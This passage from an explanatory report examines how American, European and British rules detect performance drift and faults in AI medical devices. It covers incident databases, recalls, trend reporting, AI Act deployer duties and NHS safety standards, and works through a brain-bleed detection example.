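Reports rose from 8 in three years to at least 100 in about four, a roughly ninefold increase in the yearly number. The rate per operation would not have changed if surgeons also used the system nine times as often, but Reuters does not give the number of operations. Publicity or a recall can also prompt people to report more, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about the same incident.

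Even a proven rise per operation would not show that the AI was responsible. The company may have changed other parts of the software at the same time, and damage to an artery can also result from a surgeon's technique or a patient's unusual anatomy. MAUDE reports do not contain the patient's scans, the software version and a record of what the screen showed. An expert would need these to check whether the displayed position was wrong in a single case and whether the error disappeared without the AI.

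The evidence of one fault in the system is firmer. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), a software update caused the system to show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. In September 2023, the company told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed a newer version of the software. The recall covered 141 systems, and the notice warns of possible damage to the base of the skull and leaks of the fluid around the brain.

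The recall does not settle the lawsuits. Both patients had a procedure that uses a balloon to widen the sinus opening, while the recall concerned a curette. The notice gives a "software design change" as the cause and does not mention AI.

It also does not mention whether a surgeon, a company engineer or someone else found the fault. Only one of the 40 recall examples in the *Benefit-Risk Reporting* study refers to complaints. Recall records are therefore a poor source for learning whether manufacturers, hospitals or clinicians notice problems first.

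In other cases, outsiders have to rely on the manufacturer's account. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems or user confusion, but declined to explain every case fully. The company may well be right, but readers cannot check its conclusion from the public reports.

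### Why a low count is weak evidence of safety

MAUDE does not record how often hospitals use a device. If one AI has 20 reports from a million scans and another has five from 10,000, the second has 25 times as many reports per scan, but the first would look worse in a search of the database.

People also leave out many of the events that they could report. Suppose hospitals use a brain-bleed device on 2,000 patients with a bleed each year, and it normally misses 10% of them, or 200. If staff connect one miss in five with the AI, and report one in ten of those, the FDA receives four reports. A faulty update then doubles the misses to 400, and the number of reports rises to eight. Chance alone would produce eight or more reports in about one normal year in 20, so an analyst could easily dismiss the increase. (The reporting rates are invented for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones.)

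*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* (Ceross and Bergmann, 2021) found 215 reports about standalone medical software from 2015 to 2019, compared with 5.1 million for all devices. Only 515 of the 2.6 million registered devices were software products, but they still had fewer reports each, at roughly 0.4 compared with 1.9 for devices overall. These counts are consistent with software causing fewer problems, because it cannot break inside a patient's body, but also with users failing to notice its errors, because plausible wrong answers are hard to spot.

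Drift is also hard to report because the reporting system deals with single events. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. The model is clearly wrong, but no single patient's case would show this, and MAUDE has no category for this kind of error.

A tool can also fail without anyone regarding the failure as an incident. Doctors who find a triage tool unhelpful may ignore it. They would have no injury to report, and other hospitals might keep buying the tool.

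Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if a model's training data or conditions of use have changed significantly. The update would also cover performance, including whether similar patients receive similar results. This would provide some of what recalls and incident reports miss, but manufacturers would still need hospitals to tell them about new scanners and share confirmed diagnoses.

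FDA staff would then have to analyse the updates. Current and former employees told Reuters that one of the agency's main units for AI devices lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. The unit's work included testing whether AI performance deteriorated over time. The health department says that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting AI experts.

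### ECRI's reporting network

ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has taken reports about medical devices since 1972, and ECRI extended it to AI in August 2026. It is free and confidential. If ECRI's experts find a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report that describes the problem and recommends what to do. Manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators can then act on the report.

The network covers much more than the FDA's mandatory reports. Staff can report AI errors that they caught before they reached a patient, as well as errors by tools that are not medical devices, such as AI scribes. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, respondents had encountered scribes most often (37%), followed by decision support built into the health record and by chatbots or other language-model assistants (31% each).

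ECRI has not yet published results from the AI reports. Its head, Marcus Schabacker, said in November 2026 that the first had begun to arrive, but Health Data Management does not report how many there were or what they contained.

The network will have some of the same weaknesses as MAUDE. Reporting is voluntary, people can report only what they notice, and ECRI will not automatically know how often hospitals use each tool. A rise in reports over the next year could simply mean that more hospitals have heard of the network.

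The main advantage of reporting to ECRI may be that experts follow up each report. They can ask for a missing date, software version or scanner model while staff still remember the event. ECRI also invites reports of anything that "introduced risk" into care, which should include a measured drop in an AI's sensitivity even if nobody knows of an injured patient. If a hospital reports such a drop after a scanner update, ECRI could ask other hospitals with the same AI and scanner to check their figures.

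## What do European and British rules add?

In the United States, manufacturers mostly have to deal with problems that others report to them. The European Union also requires them to look for problems. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires a manufacturer to "actively and systematically" collect data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime.

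EU law also covers more software. Its definition of a medical device includes products for the "prediction" and "prognosis" of disease, and the law has no exclusion like the one Congress made for some software that advises clinicians. A sepsis model that falls outside the FDA's rules would therefore usually be a medical device under EU law. A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients can avoid the normal approval process if it meets certain conditions, including reviewing its experience with the model and correcting any faults.

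### The manufacturer's duties, step by step

In the American example, the brain-bleed device's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% when one hospital buys a new scanner. The same case shows how the European rules work.

The manufacturer needs a surveillance plan before it sells the device. The plan must include indicators and threshold values for judging whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, but the manufacturer chooses the indicators. It could estimate sensitivity at every hospital each quarter and investigate any result below 85%. It could instead count complaints per 1,000 scans, which would probably miss the drop in sensitivity.

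The next part is clinical follow-up, in which the company collects clinical data from the device in use. The aims include confirming that the device still performs well and finding systematic misuse. For example, the company might compare the AI's output with radiologists' reports at ten hospitals. This would reveal the drop only if the hospital with the new scanner took part. A company can skip clinical follow-up if it justifies the decision in its plan.

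The company must also write periodic safety reports, at least yearly for devices in the two highest risk classes (IIb and III) and every two years for class IIa devices. Software that flags brain bleeds belongs in class IIa or higher. The reports must include sales figures and, where practicable, how often customers use the device. These figures make it possible to calculate an incident rate, which the FDA's MAUDE database does not allow. But the company does not have to publish the reports.

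The deadlines for single incidents are shorter than in the US. A manufacturer must report a serious incident, meaning one that led or might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health, within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone died or unexpectedly became seriously ill, and two days if there is a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway.

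Hospitals have few duties under the regulation. Member states must encourage staff to report suspected serious incidents, and national laws can go further.

### Would trend reporting catch the drop?

Under Article 88's trend reporting rule, a manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. The manufacturer sets out the statistical method and observation period in its surveillance plan.

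This rule is better for detecting drift than ordinary incident reporting because nobody has to link the AI to an injured patient. However, the result depends on what the company counts. Suppose 50 hospitals use the device, each sees 60 bleeds in three months, and staff complain about one in every 50 bleeds the device misses (an invented rate). The table shows what the company would expect to see over that period.

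| What the company counts | Normal | Sensitivity falls at one hospital | Sensitivity falls at all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| All missed bleeds, added together | 300 | 306 | 600 |
| Missed bleeds at the hospital with the new scanner | 6 | 12 | 12 |

When only one hospital has the problem, complaints hardly change. Even a complete count of missed bleeds across all hospitals would not reveal it, because six extra misses are well within the normal variation around 300. The company can see the drop by looking at each hospital separately, since chance alone would produce 12 or more misses at a given hospital in only about one of every 70 quarters. With 50 hospitals to check, chance would still cause a false alarm about every four months, so the company would have to follow up each alarm with more data.

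A faulty version that affected all 50 hospitals would be easier to find. The company would have about a 4% chance of receiving eleven or more complaints in a normal quarter, but roughly a two in three chance in the first quarter after the fault. Trend reporting would probably catch a bad update within a few months, but it would miss the new scanner unless the company collected confirmed diagnoses and compared hospitals.

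The company could also argue that a missed bleed is not an incident, since a device with 90% sensitivity is expected to miss some. The EU's separate regulation on laboratory tests addresses this by requiring manufacturers to report a significant increase in "expected erroneous results" compared with the stated performance. That regulation can cover AI that reads pathology slides, but not AI that reads CT scans. Adding the same requirement to the Medical Device Regulation would make it much harder for a manufacturer to dismiss a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

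### What the AI Act would require of hospitals

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for high-risk systems. An AI-enabled medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, which usually means class IIa or above.

The Act adds fairly little for manufacturers. They need a plan for monitoring performance throughout the system's life, but they can combine it with the surveillance plan they already have. They must also report serious incidents. For medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination, because device law already covers injuries. A device that missed more bleeds in all patients would fall under device law alone, but if it missed far more in one ethnic group than in others, the manufacturer might have to report under both laws.

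The bigger change is for the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer. Article 26 lists its duties.

| Hospital's duty | What it could mean for the brain-bleed device |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Use it only on the patients and scans the manufacturer specifies |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Name someone who can switch it off |
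| Make sure the input data suit the purpose, where the hospital controls them | Check whether the AI still works on the new scanner's images |
| Monitor the system according to the instructions and inform the provider where relevant | Tell the manufacturer that sensitivity has fallen to 80% |
| Suspend use and inform the provider and the authority if the system may present a risk | Stop using it on the new scanner until someone fixes the problem |
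| Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Be able to look up what the AI reported on earlier scans |

The duty to check input data fits the example especially well, because the hospital knows about its new scanner and the manufacturer may not. The duty to monitor is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the manufacturer's instructions. The Act requires these to state the system's accuracy, what maintenance it needs and how often, much like the service manual for an infusion pump. Hospitals will have a legal duty to compare the AI with 60 confirmed bleeds every quarter if the manufacturer tells them to, but if it only tells them to check that the software is running, they could comply without ever finding the drop.

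Six months is also too short for some uses. England invites women for breast screening every three years. A clinic that deleted its logs after six months could not look up what the AI had reported about a woman whose cancer appeared at her next screening.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

None of the duties in the table applies to medical devices yet. They were due to apply in August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed that date. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

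| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Surveillance, incident and trend reporting under the Medical Device Regulation | In force |
| Measures to support staff knowledge of AI (AI Act) | In force, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| Provider's monitoring plan and incident reports (AI Act) | Formally in force, but probably without effect on medical devices until August 2028 |
| Hospital's duties as deployer of a medical device (AI Act) | From 2 August 2028 |
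| The same duties for emergency patient triage systems that are not devices (AI Act) | From 2 December 2027 |

The third row needs some explanation. The three sections of the Act that the Omnibus postponed do not include the articles on the provider's monitoring and incident reports. But those articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections do include the rules that make a medical device high-risk. So providers do not yet have any high-risk medical devices to monitor under the Act.

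Many devices will still be exempt in 2028. If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a device in 2029 and have none of these duties. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030, though whether this includes public hospitals may depend on how each country classifies them.

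Under this exemption, the Act doesn't cover the case in the example, because the hospital changed its scanner but the AI's design stayed the same. A company that regularly improves its model may come under the Act sooner than one that leaves it unchanged for years.

The duty to support staff knowledge of AI applies to all AI systems, including scribes. A hospital must consider what its staff already know and how they will use the tool, but it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of knowledge. Training may help staff recognise misuse, but they cannot learn from it that a tool's sensitivity has fallen.

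### The argument over duplicated duties

Manufacturers complain that they must satisfy two overlapping laws. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* reports that MedTech Europe, their trade association, called parts of the rules unclear, fragmented and duplicative. One example was the definition of a "substantial modification", which matters to any company that wants to update a model. The association asked for a delay until August 2029, a year longer than it got. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that experts at a conference in Barcelona also wanted a more streamlined framework.

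The European Parliament and Council hold that the two laws complement each other, because the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy. They still made some concessions. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit where device law gives equal protection. By September 2027, it must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template. An earlier version of the Act would have required a common template, which might have made it easier to compare companies' monitoring.

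In December 2025, the Commission proposed a wider reform of the device regulations that would make them the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Trevino adds in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the proposal would relax the classification of certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates. If software moved down to class I, its maker would no longer have to write periodic safety reports, and the software would normally stop being high-risk under the AI Act.

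In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned of a "sector exit" from the AI Act. Some of its members earn money by assessing devices, so it has an interest in keeping outside checks. But the treatment of industrial machinery suggests that the concern is reasonable. The Omnibus took machinery out of most of the AI Act and required the Commission to write similar requirements into machinery law. These include the provider's monitoring and incident reports, but not the duties of the organisation that uses the system.

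If medical devices were treated the same way, little would change for manufacturers, because device law already makes them monitor their products, but hospitals would lose their Article 26 duties, which have almost no equivalent in the Medical Device Regulation. The complaint about duplication is therefore fair for manufacturers but a poor reason to drop Article 26.

The reform is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee has backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December. The member states agreed their own position on 8 December, which TÜV-Verband criticises in *Medizinprodukte* for reducing independent checks and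 AI safety requirements. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

### Britain's device rules

The UK left the EU before the Medical Device Regulation took effect, so device law in Great Britain is still based on older European rules, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. In June 2025, new regulations brought Great Britain's rules on post-market surveillance much closer to the EU's. Manufacturers selling in Great Britain must now have a surveillance plan, report trends and write periodic safety reports. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or less if someone has died or there is a threat to public health. The brain-bleed example would turn out much the same as in the EU.

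An important difference is how the rules classify products. Under the British rules, companies place many AI products in class I, the lowest class, which lets them declare compliance themselves. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that this leaves the benefits and risks of such products poorly understood. Class I products also need only a simpler surveillance report.

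The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the UK. Its expert group, whose work Rotalinti and colleagues describe, suggests assessing detected drift by its speed, size, cause and possible effect on patients. In the example, sensitivity fell by ten points as soon as the new scanner arrived, and a missed bleed can kill, so the response should be quick. The same fall over five years in a tool for a mild condition could wait for the next planned update. The group also lists statistical tests and accuracy measures for detecting drift, but somebody with access to the hospital's data has to apply them.

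### The national commission's proposals

In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent commission to advise on regulating healthcare AI. Its call for evidence received 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). About two-thirds wanted more post-market surveillance. People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so the figures may not represent doctors or hospitals in general.

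The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The most useful one for the brain-bleed device is probably a process for manufacturers to report declining performance. A fall to 80% could then be reportable without anyone having to decide whether a missed bleed was an incident. HTN also lists more regular performance reports, fines for companies that break the rules, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals would set out who is responsible for which safeguards.

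The commission also wants new AI to start with a limited authorisation, which the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use the AI under close supervision while the company collected evidence for a fuller authorisation. This could reveal faults that tests on stored data miss, like the image-format problem in Toronto. But HTN reports that the first users would be hospitals that can show they are ready for AI. A device could do well there and then fail at a hospital with older scanners and no data team, so monitoring would have to continue after the fuller authorisation.

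The proposals in *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, are not binding, and the government has not yet formally responded to them.

### NHS safety standards and conditional use

Hospitals in England must manage the clinical risks of the health IT systems they introduce, a duty that most American hospitals lack. A mandatory standard, DCB0160, requires an NHS organisation to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. A companion standard, DCB0129, applies to the manufacturer.

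DCB0160 covers health IT whether or not it is a medical device, including the AI scribes that the MHRA recently confirmed are not devices. According to HTN, these include products intended solely to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. A hospital using one would still have to consider, for example, what could happen if it left an allergy out of a note.

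For the brain-bleed device, the hazard log should include missed bleeds, and the hospital should review the safety case when it replaces the scanner. That review would be a good time to retest the AI, but it depends on someone telling the safety officer about the new scanner. The standard also requires the hospital to manage risks without prescribing regular measurements of accuracy, so a hospital could have a complete safety file but no recent figure for sensitivity.

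The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, can recommend a product on condition that somebody collects the missing evidence. In January 2025, it recommended four AI products that help staff find fractures on X-rays in urgent care. The companies must confirm that they have agreements to collect the evidence, and must update NICE every year. If they don't, NICE can withdraw the recommendation. In 2023, NICE asked for more research before recommending AI that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays, but let hospitals that already used such software continue as part of an evaluation.

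Conditional recommendations give companies a commercial reason to measure how their products perform in ordinary hospitals, which few other rules do. But companies can stop measuring once NICE has made its decision. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine two years later, the evidence from the trial period will not show whether the AI still works with it.

### Who will read the reports?

Rules that produce more data help patients only if someone has time to analyse the data. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, said the "real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI. Hospitals' ability to do this was also one of the main topics in the commission's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*, along with better feedback to staff who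 report incidents. The commission proposes a toolkit to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for AI. This costs less than hiring a data scientist, but hospitals would still need someone to link the AI's output to patients' diagnoses.

Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, argues that the new monitoring duties will help only if governments enforce and fund them. In the EU, national authorities were created late, which the European Parliament and Council give as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A regulator with few AI specialists might do better to ask every manufacturer for one comparable figure, such as yearly sensitivity by make of scanner, than to collect long reports in different formats.

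No European or British trend report, periodic safety report or clinical follow-up is documented as the first to reveal drift in a clinical AI. Researchers found the Scottish breast-screening fault, and the London study team found the high recall rate at a review it had planned itself. European field safety notices show that manufacturers correct AI devices, but a correction may follow a complaint or the company's own tests.

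The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England, has begun to look at AI scribes in hospitals. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) says HSSIB is doing so because use of the technology is growing faster than understanding of its safety. It does not mention any reported fault as a reason.

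The lack of examples is only weak evidence that the duties don't work. The British regulations are only 18 months old, and a company that finds drift through its own surveillance can correct it without publishing the data. The British commission wants the public to be able to search for safety information on each AI device, including adverse incidents. If people could also search for measured losses of accuracy and how each was found, researchers could check whether the reporting duties reveal faults that hospitals miss.
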